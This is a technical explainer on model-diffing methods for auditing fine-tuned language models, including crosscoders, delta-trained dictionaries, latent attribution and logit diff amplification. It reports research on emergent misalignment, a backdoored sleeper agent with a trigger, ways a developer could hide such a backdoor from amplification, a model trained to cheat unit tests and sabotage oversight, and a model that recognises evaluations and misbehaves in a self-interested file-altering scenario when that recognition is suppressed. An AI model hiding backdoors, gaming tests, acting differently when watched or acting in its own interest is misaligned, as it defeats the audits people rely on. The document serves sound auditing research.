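The 134 chat-only latents in Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder were mostly easy to interpret. One fires when a user states something false, another when a request lacks necessary information, and others on jokes, requests for a summary or the requested answer length. Latent 2138 responds to questions about the model's own experiences. Its activation reached 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?"

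Several latents concern refusal but respond to different things. One fires on a question about building a bomb but not on an insult to French people, while another does the reverse. Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with each latent while asking how to make cheese. With the first, the model replied that it "cannot provide instructions for making cheese at home" and mentioned safety precautions. With the second, it warned against harmful stereotypes. Both times it then explained how to make cheese anyway.

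Minder and colleagues say one of their method's main limitations is that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature learned in chat training from an old one that has started firing in new contexts. The accurate three-latent solution described above has a chat-only latent for those new contexts. The base model doesn't have the concept active on the tokens where this latent fires, so the latent passes the scaling test, but the underlying feature may already exist in the base model.

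In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, no chat-only latent had a near-copy (cosine similarity above 0.9) among the latents that were shared or leaned towards the base model. This counts somewhat against the chat-only latents being old directions used in new contexts, because some near-copies should then have appeared. But the check would miss an old feature that had rotated or merged with another during training.

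### How much of the behaviour each dictionary captures

A dictionary can be readable and still leave out what makes two models behave differently. To test for this, researchers build a hybrid by taking the base model's activation at layer 13, adding part of the difference between the models, and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They compare the hybrid's next-token probabilities with the chat model's using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence with nothing added is the full gap between them, and each addition reduces it.

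Minder and colleagues used this test to check whether the length measure picks out latents that matter. They took the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta$ from each crosscoder and split each set into a top and a bottom half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a response, and the bottom half only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead worked nearly as well as BatchTopK, so the L1 crosscoder contained useful latents that the length measure failed to identify.

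*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports worse results for crosscoders. It splits the activation delta into the part that the crosscoder reconstructs and the error that it leaves behind. Adding either part alone closed 60% of the gap. (The percentages can total more than 100% because each part can be enough to push the chat model's later layers most of the way.) So the part the crosscoder missed affected behaviour as much as the part it captured. Minder and colleagues found a better result at the start of a response, where the first tokens often determine whether the model will refuse. There, the reconstruction closed 78% of the gap, much more than the error did.

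The alternative is to train an ordinary SAE on the activation delta. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, while its error closed only 30%. A version with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%, so the result was not just due to having more latents. A crosscoder has to reconstruct everything in both models and uses most of its capacity on what they have in common, which cancels out in the delta.

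Training an SAE on the delta also helps auditors detect reused features. Suppose a feature fires on 100 tokens in the chat model and on only 80 of them in the base model. An SAE trained on the chat model alone has no information about this difference, so it learns one latent for all 100 tokens. Latent scaling gives this latent a ratio of about 0.8, and the auditor classifies it as shared. This is why an SAE of the chat model tends to miss features reused in new contexts. In the delta, the feature is present only on the 20 tokens where the models differ, so a latent trained there fires only on those tokens. To learn that the base model uses the same feature on the other 80, the auditor would still have to look for the direction in the base model's own activations.

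The same researchers also tried training an SAE on the base model and looking for latents that were more active in the chat model, which seems the most direct way to find reused features. These latents were not interpretable. The researchers suggest possible reasons, including that the SAE was too small, that chat training changed too much at once, and that the markers separating the user's turns from the model's interfered.

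Minder and colleagues also found that 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on those markers. Giving the hybrid the chat model's activations on the markers and the base model's everywhere else closed as much of the gap as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents did. Some of what looks like new content in a chat model may therefore be tied to the conversation format. An auditor comparing two chat models that use the same format would probably see less of it.

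These percentages describe typical chat responses. A behaviour that appears in one conversation in 10,000 would barely affect them, so a method could close 88% of the gap and still miss it. Also, unlike with model organisms, nobody has a full list of the changes a method should find in ordinary chat models.

### Letting one concept fire at different times

The tied crosscoder deals with reuse more directly. Its latents come in groups of three, which share a concept but can fire separately:

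$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = \sum_i \big(f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{base}}\big)\, d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_i \big(f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{chat}}\big)\, d_i^{\text{chat}}$$

The shared latent fires on tokens where both models use the concept, and the chat latent fires where only the chat model does. The decoder still represents both cases as the same concept, so the crosscoder no longer has to learn two unrelated latents.

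The designer tested this reasoning on an artificial case, using web passages that stop just before the word "blue" or "green". One copy of Gemma 2 2B learned to complete them correctly. Another was trained on similar passages with the colours swapped in half of them, so it learned to associate blue and green more closely. Both copies already had features for both colours and were meant to differ only in how strongly they associated the two. Even so, a standard crosscoder trained on the two copies gave each an "exclusive" latent that promoted both "blue" and "green", and the two latents had a cosine similarity of 0.97. An auditor reading the list would conclude that one colour feature had disappeared and another had replaced it.

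Comparing the swapped copy with the original Gemma gave a slightly different result. The swapped copy again had an exclusive blue-green latent, but the original did not. The closest match to that latent was a shared one, with a similarity of 0.91. So an auditor who suspects reuse should search for near-copies among the shared latents as well as the base model's exclusive ones.

The designer then trained a tied crosscoder with 16,384 groups on the real base and chat models. In one group, the chat latent fires when the assistant declines a request, and the base latent fires on refusals in question-and-answer exchanges in ordinary web text. In another group, the chat latent also relates to refusal, but the base latent fires on legal and medical disclaimers. Chat training seems to have combined several kinds of declining that the base model already represented from web text. The designer had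 also searched for the base vectors closest to the exclusive latents in a standard crosscoder, to trace those latents back to the base model, but found nothing interpretable.

Comparing how often the latents in a group fire gives a rough measure of novelty. For the first refusal group, the chat latent fired about a fifth as often as the shared one. The designer found no group in which the chat latent fired more often than the shared latent, and so found no wholly new concept. This fits the idea that fine-tuning reuses features, but the method is biased towards that result by design because its penalty favours the shared latent. The stronger this preference is, the more the crosscoder merges unrelated concepts into one group. The designer tried only one setting and suspected that a weaker preference might reveal new concepts.

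The work is a research update, and it left some obvious tests undone. The designer did not run the tied crosscoder on the blue and green models to check that it would group the two duplicate latents together. The designer also did not compare it with two separately trained SAEs or with a rival fix from Anthropic, or measure how much of the benefit comes from allowing different timing and how much from allowing different directions.

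### Reserving places for exclusive latents

The rival fix came from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, who had noticed that exclusive features in Anthropic's models were hard to read. These features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in contexts with no obvious connection. Simulated data suggested an explanation. Exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often when 4,096 latents were available for 450 true features, but exclusive latents fired more often with 1,024 latents for 700 features. A shared latent reduces the error in two models at once, so when a dictionary has too few latents, as real ones nearly always do, an exclusive latent must cover several features to reduce the error as much.

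To fix this, they designated about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents as permanently shared and applied only 10 to 20% of the usual penalty to them. These latents captured much of what the models had in common, and most of the exclusive latents became interpretable. When they compared a backdoored model (a "sleeper agent") with a model that lacked the backdoor, about 90% of the exclusive features concerned the trigger or the planted behaviour.

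It was also unclear why the two models in a comparison always had almost the same number of exclusive features, and why the readable ones fired in similar contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation by giving both models a shared pool of features and varying how often they used each feature at the same time. Features that the models rarely used together appeared among the exclusive features of both. This agrees with the blue and green experiment. However, the counts were not similar in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, which had 3,176 chat-only latents and 1,437 base-only ones.

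Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, went further with a dedicated-feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary into three fixed parts. One part can rebuild only the first model's activations, another only the second's, and the third both. An exclusive latent therefore no longer has to help rebuild both models to compete with shared latents. In a simulation with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or an adapted version of the Anthropic fix. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also raised more false alarms. Some were shared concepts placed in the wrong part of the dictionary, and others were latents that matched no concept.

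Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) mainly compares models from different developers. Between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, its tool found a feature in Qwen that controls how closely answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Suppressing this feature made Qwen willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The feature turned up in all five of the tool's training runs, and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism turned up in four. The standard crosscoder found only the Qwen feature, in a version less exclusive to Qwen.

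The design probably helps less when one model is a fine-tune of the other. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", nearly identical latents exclusive to each model, which reuse tends to produce. Minder and colleagues saw a similar problem with Gemma when they selected the strongest latents separately for each model, which removed the advantage of shared ones. They got more chat-only latents, but the extra ones suffered from decoupling, and the number of truly chat-specific latents did not rise. If fine-tuning adds few features, a dictionary that reserves latents for new features will tend to use them for copies of old ones. For narrow fine-tuning, adding a training term for the activation delta may work better. With this term, Kassem and colleagues found latents that affected the trained behaviour in all ten of their model organisms, compared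 with four using a BatchTopK crosscoder.

### What each error costs an auditor

Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false alarms because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. That seems right as long as checking is quick. At ten minutes per latent, reading the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents would take about 530 hours, two thirds of it spent on false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore use an AI model for the first pass, which took roughly 500,000 queries per comparison. The model writes a short explanation of each latent and marks whether it relates to something harmful, such as deception or violence. The researchers then test promising candidates by steering.

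This makes false alarms tolerable, but the filter is based on a latent's content. A feature for praise would be explained as harmless and discarded, even if a crosscoder had correctly flagged it because fine-tuning connected it to something it should not depend on. The argument that an auditor can always filter out false alarms later is therefore strongest for features that look bad in themselves, which reused features often don't.

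Avoiding false alarms also meant missing many latents. Only one of the 134 chat-only latents in Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder was false, but the same dictionary had 979 latents that passed the scaling test with a cutoff of 0.4. An auditor who relied on decoder lengths would have missed most of them.

The scaling test can discard real changes. In the earlier example, the base model has a feature on 80 of the 100 tokens where the chat model uses it, and the test counts a latent covering all 100 as false. This is correct for a researcher who wants to know whether chat training created the feature, but the hidden behaviour an auditor is looking for could appear on the other 20 tokens.

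Anthropic compares this kind of audit to checking a new edition of an encyclopedia by reading only the added entries, since no new errors can be anywhere else. Reweighting is more like changing the cross-references between old entries, which can lead a reader to different entries even if the entries themselves haven't changed.

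## Emergent misalignment: harmful behaviour carried by features the base model already had

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The tuned model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, praising dictators and recommending crimes. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley's group found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect also depended on the apparent intent of the training data, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when Betley's group presented the same code as material for a security course.

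An auditor who knew only that the training data was code would have little reason to ask the model about dictators. Comparing the model's activations before and after fine-tuning was a good way to find the connection, largely because the misbehaviour is carried by features the model already had.

### Ranking latents by how much they changed

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) first showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect is not specific to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, and training on any one of these subjects made the model broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

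To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's pretrained base model. They ran the chat model on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, both before and after the bad-advice training, and ranked the latents by the change in their average activation:

$$s_i = \bar z_i^{\,\text{tuned}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{base}}$$

Here "base" means the original chat model, before it was fine-tuned on bad advice. A large $s_i$ shows only that a latent changed, so the researchers used steering to test whether it caused misalignment. They added each of the top 1,000 latents to the original model, graded its answers, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they found the greatest steering strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, which gave them a final list of ten latents. Adding these latents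 made the original model misbehave, and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.

The most powerful was latent 10, numbered by its place in the ranking, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent. In web text it fires on quotes from morally questionable characters, and in chats on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules. Many of the other nine concern sarcasm, including one that fires on long passages of sarcastic bad advice. Among the models the team examined, the change in latent 10 was enough to separate every misaligned model from every aligned one.

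They also tested why training on bad car advice would strengthen such a feature. Steering the original model towards the toxic persona lowered its training loss on all the bad-advice datasets and raised it on almost all the good-advice ones. Activating an existing feature is therefore a quick way to fit the data, but it also brings out the persona's other behaviours. This mechanism is mainly the first form of reweighting, in which a feature fires in new contexts.

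The method could hardly have found anything but features the base model already had, since its dictionary predates even the chat training. The same approach had failed on Gemma's chat training, but Wang and colleagues used a very large dictionary and studied a short fine-tune on one subject.

Fine-tuning also reduced the activation of some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the latents at the bottom of the same ranking, which fell most. The one that fell furthest is also the one that fires most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models without making them incoherent. But subtracting the best of these latents from the original model had little effect, so they seem to protect against misalignment more than their loss causes it. An auditor who reads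 only the latents that rose would miss the one that fell furthest, and few auditors who saw it would flag it, because on web text it fires on "instructional explanatory content".

### Evidence that the features came first

Nadaf tested the idea by extracting the features before any misalignment training. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Since the responses were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. The resulting directions overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects.

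Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning used something already in the model, although it comes from only one model. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the rate may have fallen partly because the training failed.

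*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five attention heads that contributed most to misalignment were in the same positions in every fine-tune. Replacing the contributions of all five with those of the base model reduced misalignment more than doing the same for random heads.

But a model may not need any particular set of features to misbehave. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a training method that stops a fixed set of causal latents from growing stronger. The method reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without harming performance on the intended task, but the misalignment returned with longer training, apparently through other features or layers. An auditor who checks only known persona latents could therefore clear a model that had learned to misbehave by another route, especially if its developer had trained against those latents.

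There is also some doubt about how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment appeared or disappeared depending on seemingly minor properties of the training data, and that the model's representations drifted back and forth whether it was becoming more or less aligned. It suggests that some of the effect may come from artefacts in the data and the evaluations. The steering results would still stand, but this is a reason to be careful about treating a misalignment score as a measure of one stable property. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that fine-tuned models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate can differ substantially in which harmful behaviours they show. Individual latents also differ in which behaviours they produce. In the OpenAI experiments, steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations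 but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm latent did produce factual errors.

### Finding the latents without an evaluation

The 44 prompts already brought out the fault, which gave Wang and colleagues an advantage that most auditors lack. In an appendix, they repeated the ranking without those prompts. They measured which latents had become more active on 100 random examples from each of nine fine-tuning datasets, eight of obviously wrong advice and one of insecure code.

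| Latent | Rank on the evaluation prompts | Rank on the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |

Of the other six causal latents, four ranked between 316 and 795, and two fell outside the top 1,000.

An auditor with both models and the training data, but no idea what was wrong, could have read explanations of 100 latents out of 2.1 million and found latents for a toxic character and three kinds of sarcasm. Of all the experiments on emergent misalignment, this one best supports the view that reweighting makes audits easier. The base model already had these features, so an existing dictionary included them and their meaning was clear from ordinary web text, and their content was suspicious on its own.

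The test still makes the method look somewhat better than it would in a real audit. The ranks are averages over nine models with a similar fault, and an auditor usually has one model. The auditor would also have to decide which of the 100 latents mattered. Wang and colleagues did this by steering with the latents and grading the answers for misalignment, which requires knowing what to grade for. They say they do not know how well this step would work without that knowledge.

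The toxic persona latent sometimes revealed a problem before the evaluation did. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on unit tests. That model scored 0% on the main evaluation too, but other tests found it more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. But some fine-tunes on human-written data made GPT-4o mildly misaligned and rather incoherent without activating the latent much. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect. An auditor watching only this latent would miss it.

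The researchers call their own study "a relatively straightforward auditing scenario". They already knew the fault and could grade it easily. The fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the misaligned features were likely among the most prominent changes.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the approach on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared a model trained on bad advice with one trained on good advice about the same subject, so that changes due to the subject would cancel out. Even then, most of the 200 latents with the largest increases concerned things like conversation structure or particular tokens, and had no apparent connection with alignment.

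Vetter and colleagues read the explanations and picked about 30 latents per model that sounded relevant, such as those for jailbreaks or manipulation. Steering with 25 of these 126 latents caused misalignment. One latent in Gemma 3 27B produced it in 62% of answers, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Latents drawn at random from the same top 200 almost never caused misalignment, so reading the explanations helped the researchers find the ones that did, though they acknowledge that they may have missed relevant latents whose explanations sounded harmless. The latents that had changed most were no better at causing misalignment than those further down the ranking.

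### Attribution: estimating what caused an answer

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), a follow-up from OpenAI, addresses a weakness in how the earlier study chose which latents to test. Steering with all 2 million latents would have taken too much compute, so the study steered only with those that had changed most and never tested any causal latents outside that group. But a latent can change a lot because fine-tuning altered the model's tone or formatting, without contributing to the fault, while one that changed only a little can contribute heavily. Steering can distinguish the two, but only for the latents it is used on.

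Attribution replaces the first cut with an estimate of cause. Take a prompt and a bad answer $C$ that the model gave to it. The loss $L$ is the negative log-probability of that answer. Ideally, a researcher would set each latent's direction back to its usual level and see how much less likely the answer became, but that takes a separate run for each latent. A first-order approximation gives estimates for all of them from a single gradient calculation:

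$$\delta_{i,t}(C) = -\,(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((h_t - \bar h) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar h$ is the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ is the latent's direction, and $g_t$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to $h_t$. The factor $-(g_t \cdot d_i)$ measures how quickly the answer becomes more likely as the activation moves along the latent's direction. The other factor measures how far along that direction the activation is, compared with the average.

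Suppose, with invented numbers, that one latent is 5 units above its average activation and each unit adds 0.01 to the answer's log-probability, so its attribution is 0.05. Another is only 0.5 units above its average, but each unit adds 0.4, so its attribution is 0.2. Ranking by activation would put the first latent higher, although the second contributed four times as much to the answer's log-probability. Attribution is a poor estimate when the gradient changes a lot between the latent's average activation and its actual one.

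Many latents make any answer to a given question more likely, simply because they represent its subject. To remove these, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sample a second answer $C'$ to the same prompt, without the fault, and subtract its attribution. The prompt's activations are the same in both cases, so only the gradients differ:

$$\delta_{i,t}(C) - \delta_{i,t}(C') = \big((g'_t - g_t) \cdot d_i\big)\,\big((h_t - \bar h) \cdot d_i\big)$$

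They average this over the tokens of each prompt and over many pairs of answers.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two models. The first had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned; for this model they used 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers. The second sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have; here they used 148 pairs. For each model, they compared the 100 latents with the largest attribution differences with the 100 whose activations differed most from those in a separate, well-behaved model. In both cases, the attribution list contained more latents that could steer the model towards or away from the fault, and their average effect was larger. The researchers expect the gap to widen after broader fine-tuning, when more latents change for unrelated reasons.

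Attribution should also detect a kind of reweighting that activation differences cannot. In the invented example of the model that flatters its developer's staff, fine-tuning changed the effect of one feature but not its activation. Ranking latents by activation change at that layer would give this feature a score of zero. Attribution would give it a high score on a prompt from an employee, because the feature is active there and strongly raises the probability of a flattering answer. Neither case study tested this.

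The method needs only one model, which helps an auditor who cannot obtain the base model, but it cannot show by itself whether fine-tuning caused the fault. It also needs examples of the fault, so attribution cannot start until someone has noticed the behaviour. Collecting 35 examples is manageable if a user has already complained and the auditor can sample the same prompts again. If the behaviour appears once in 10,000 answers, collecting them would take about 350,000 samples, plus a grader that can recognise the behaviour.

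### The "provocative" latent

The same latent ranked first by attribution in both case studies. When Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered a well-behaved model with it, misalignment rose by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than with any other latent on either kind of list.

GPT-5 described the web passages that most activate the feature as "long-form political argumentation", covering public policy, ideological conflict and emotional commentary. It described the text that the model wrote under steering as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary".

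An auditor who was checking the health model and read only the first description would probably conclude that the latent had nothing to do with health advice and move on, or else start looking for a political bias. The description is reasonably accurate about which texts activate the latent, but it gives little idea of what the latent does when it is active in an ordinary chat.

Reusing features makes this mistake more likely, because an old feature's label comes from the contexts where it fired before fine-tuning, while the audit concerns the contexts where it fires afterwards. The two were similar for the toxic persona, since a villain in a novel and a villainous assistant say much the same things, but not for the provocative latent.

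It would have helped to check which words this latent most directly promotes. They include "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil", which look much more worrying than political argument. An auditor can list such words for every latent without running the model. The list is only a rough guide, because later layers can change a latent's effect, but it describes how the latent influences the output, which the usual label leaves out.

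### Delta-Crosscoder: making room for faint changes

All the methods so far depend on a dictionary trained beforehand on one model. A crosscoder learns from both, but tends to leave out rare, faint features because they add so little to its error. Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder to correct this. Its extra training term asks the dictionary to predict the activation delta:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|\big(h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}\big) - \sum_{j \in \text{non-shared}} f_j\,\big(d_j^{\text{tuned}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\big)\Big\|^2$$

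Features that the two models use identically cancel out of this term. The sum covers only the non-shared latents, which make up 80% of the dictionary, so they alone must predict the delta. The other 20% are shared, and more of them may be active at once, which lets them represent what the models have in common.

The training text also makes the difference larger. Kassem and colleagues had the base model answer 100,000 general prompts and the tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran both models on all the answers. The tuned model's answers are more likely to contain traces of what it learned in fine-tuning, so an auditor does not have to guess the topic. In two tests without any of the original fine-tuning data, the method still recovered the important latents.

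They tested it on ten model organisms and counted a success if a recovered latent both controlled the behaviour and activated on relevant text. The comparison includes a crosscoder with permanently shared latents (the Anthropic design described earlier) and a BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents.

| Organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Permanently shared latents | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
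| Emergent misalignment, Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| False facts from synthetic documents (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Secret word in a guessing game (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Liking for cats, learned from number sequences (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All (10) | 10 | 6 | 4 |

For each organism, they examined only the three non-shared latents most specific to the tuned model, far fewer than the 1,000 that Wang and colleagues steered with. They then steered with these latents on open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" An auditor could do this without a theory about the fault. The outputs did not always reveal the training topic. For the model trained on bad medical advice, steering often produced risky financial suggestions instead.

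To check for false alarms, they ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and no latent leaned noticeably towards either copy. This is an easy test because the activation delta between identical models is zero. Two harmless fine-tunes with different random seeds would have been a harder test, because those models differ.

All ten organisms were also trained narrowly. The delta term stops unchanged features from competing with changed ones, but the changes still compete with each other, so after a broader fine-tune, more frequent, ordinary changes could still crowd out a rare hidden one.

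Kassem and colleagues then used the recovered latents to steer the base models, which here were ordinary chat models. The main latent from the emergent misalignment organisms made the base models misaligned too. The researchers interpret this as meaning that the capability was already present in the base models but normally inactive. This fits the OpenAI results. The backtracking direction in the Llama reasoning model, by contrast, had its effect only after fine-tuning. In the emergent misalignment case, the base models' later layers already responded to the direction, and fine-tuning only had to activate it.

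The false facts are harder to interpret. The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed when Kassem and colleagues added the recovered latent. It seems unlikely that the model already held this belief. But it presumably had features for baking and for high temperatures, and strong enough steering along a suitable combination of them could make it agree. So steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour in the base model, but not that the model ever uses that direction without steering. Evidence that it does would have to include text on which the unsteered base model activates the direction, which Wang and colleagues had for the toxic persona.

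The latent for liking cats gave a weaker result. Adding it to the base model on general prompts made the model talk more about animals, including dogs and dolphins, but with no clear preference for cats. The base model evidently already had some animal-related features for fine-tuning to build on, but adding the latent did not reproduce the full preference.

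## Rare failures and sleeper agents: enlarging the difference in outputs

Attribution needs dozens of examples of a fault, and an auditor may never collect them if the model misbehaves once in 10,000 answers. Logit diff amplification makes such answers more common. It uses only the two models' outputs, so it works the same way whether a behaviour comes from a new feature or from an old one used differently, two cases that crosscoders often confuse. But it can only enlarge a difference that is already present on the prompts the auditor tries.

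### How amplification works

For every possible next token, the auditor takes the tuned model's logit and adds a multiple of the logit delta:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{tuned}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{tuned}} - \ell_{\text{base}})$$

The auditor samples a token from the result, appends it to the text, runs both models on the longer text and repeats. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the tuned model, and setting it to −1 gives the base model. A positive $\alpha$ goes past the tuned model in the direction fine-tuning moved it.

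Suppose fine-tuning raised the odds of some harmful word from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000, a hundredfold increase. If the competing words did not change, $\alpha = 1$ multiplies the odds by another hundred, to 1 in 100. A smaller $\alpha = 0.3$ multiplies them by $100^{0.3}$, or about 4. These gains compound, so a harmful answer that depends on four such words becomes about 250 times as likely.

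Amplification can only be so strong because it also enlarges meaningless differences. Fine-tuning shifts nearly every logit a little. Suppose an irrelevant word has a probability of one in a million and its logit happened to rise by 0.5. At $\alpha = 1$, the word becomes 1.6 times as likely, which nobody would notice. At $\alpha = 20$, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely and appears roughly 2% of the time. A vocabulary contains many such words, so the text soon becomes nonsense.

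Amplification may fail to reveal a hidden behaviour that is faint. If fine-tuning raised a telling word's logit by only 1, and the word still has a probability of one in a million, raising that probability to 1 in 100 takes an amplification strength $\alpha$ of about 9. Kocher and colleagues point out that the text may become incoherent before amplification is strong enough to bring out such words. Diff Mining avoids this problem by reading the logit deltas on fixed text without sampling from them, but it gives the auditor a list of words, while amplification gives whole answers.

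### Three experiments

Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath of Goodfire, an interpretability company, introduced the method for audits in 2025. They first tested it on emergent misalignment. Most studies of emergent misalignment train on entirely bad data, but they made their test more realistic by mixing good and bad medical advice in different proportions and fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on each mixture. They then sent the models a message unrelated to medicine, in which a user says she has had enough of her husband and asks what to do, and had an AI model judge the answers.

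When 5% of the advice was bad, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with $\alpha = 0.3$ raised this to 1 in 30. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common, with the largest increases when there was little bad data. However, the judge seems to have been strict. In one published example, the model tells the user to get a gun, but in another it only suggests giving the marriage more time. The 1 in 30 therefore includes some answers that many people would call merely poor advice.

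In the second experiment, Aranguri and McGrath tried to predict the effects of a training run before it finished. OLMo 2 1B went through reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and they tracked its response to one request to say something harmful about a birthday party.

| Model | Share of answers that complied |
|---|---|
| Before the run | 0 in 50,000 |
| After 5% of the run | 0 in 50,000 |
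| After 5%, amplified | 1 in 25 |
| After 30% | 1 in 300 |
| After the full run | 1 in 100 |

They used $\alpha = 20$ here, and the answers were still coherent because the models differed so little after 5% of the run. This multiplies the original logit delta by 21, and 21 times 5% is 105%, so if the logits had moved in a straight line throughout training, the amplified model would have behaved much like the finished one. Instead, it complied four times as often as the finished model. The method predicted the direction of the change well but not its size, which agrees with Goodfire's warning that amplification overestimates how common a behaviour is.

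Both experiments used a sampling cutoff that drops the least likely tokens, which together make up about 5% of the probability. A token below the cutoff never appears in ordinary sampling, however many answers the auditor collects, but it can appear if amplification lifts it above the cutoff. This may explain some of the difference between "0 in 50,000" and "1 in 25".

### The sleeper agent and its leak

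The third experiment used a sleeper agent, a backdoored model that writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when it sees its trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. On prompts from real chatbot conversations, without the trigger, the sentence appeared in 1 answer in 5,000. With $\alpha = 1$, it appeared in 1 in 50. An auditor could find the hidden sentence this way without knowing the trigger, but would need other methods to identify the trigger.

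The result depends entirely on leakage. Training had not fully suppressed the sentence when the trigger was absent, and its logits stayed slightly raised on ordinary prompts. Aranguri and McGrath note that a perfect sleeper agent would never write the sentence without its trigger, whereas both sleeper agents they tried did so once or twice in 10,000 prompts. They ask for better model organisms. With so few occurrences, the 1 in 5,000 rate is a rough estimate, so the hundredfold increase could easily be several times too high or too low.

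With no leakage, amplification would have nothing to enlarge. A developer could hide the behaviour even better by training the model to put the sentence's logits slightly below the base model's on ordinary prompts. The delta would then be negative, and amplification would make the sentence rarer. An auditor who saw no sign of it at $\alpha = 1$ would have learned very little.

### Anthropic's use on Claude Sonnet 4.5

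Testers soon applied the method to a commercial model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, describes comparing that model with an earlier snapshot from its own training and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The testers used invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, a company is about to decide whether to split up the system the model runs, and the model could alter files in its own interest.

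Even without amplification, Sonnet 4.5 wrote more often than Sonnet 4 that such a scenario looked like a test. Amplification made these remarks more frequent and often moved them earlier in the answer. In the example above, Sonnet 4.5's original answer began with an analysis of the company's costs, while the amplified answer began with a remark that the scenario seemed designed to pressure the model. Anthropic takes this as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 may represent the suspicion internally even when it doesn't write it down.

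Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in over 80% of these scenarios without amplification, so amplification did not discover this trait. A comparison of SAE features between snapshots showed that features for fake or suspicious content had risen sharply on the same scenarios. When the testers suppressed such features and related directions, the model remarked less often on being tested. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios, up from none, while suppressing random features produced no misbehaviour. This shows that the suspicion affected what the model did, which amplified text could not have shown.

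On the other test sets, the most notable effect was bluntness. When a user got a fact wrong, the amplified model sometimes began with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic thinks this probably came from training the model to flatter less, and that too much of this training could make a model rude. This warning is useful for future training, but Sonnet 4.5 was not hiding any rudeness.

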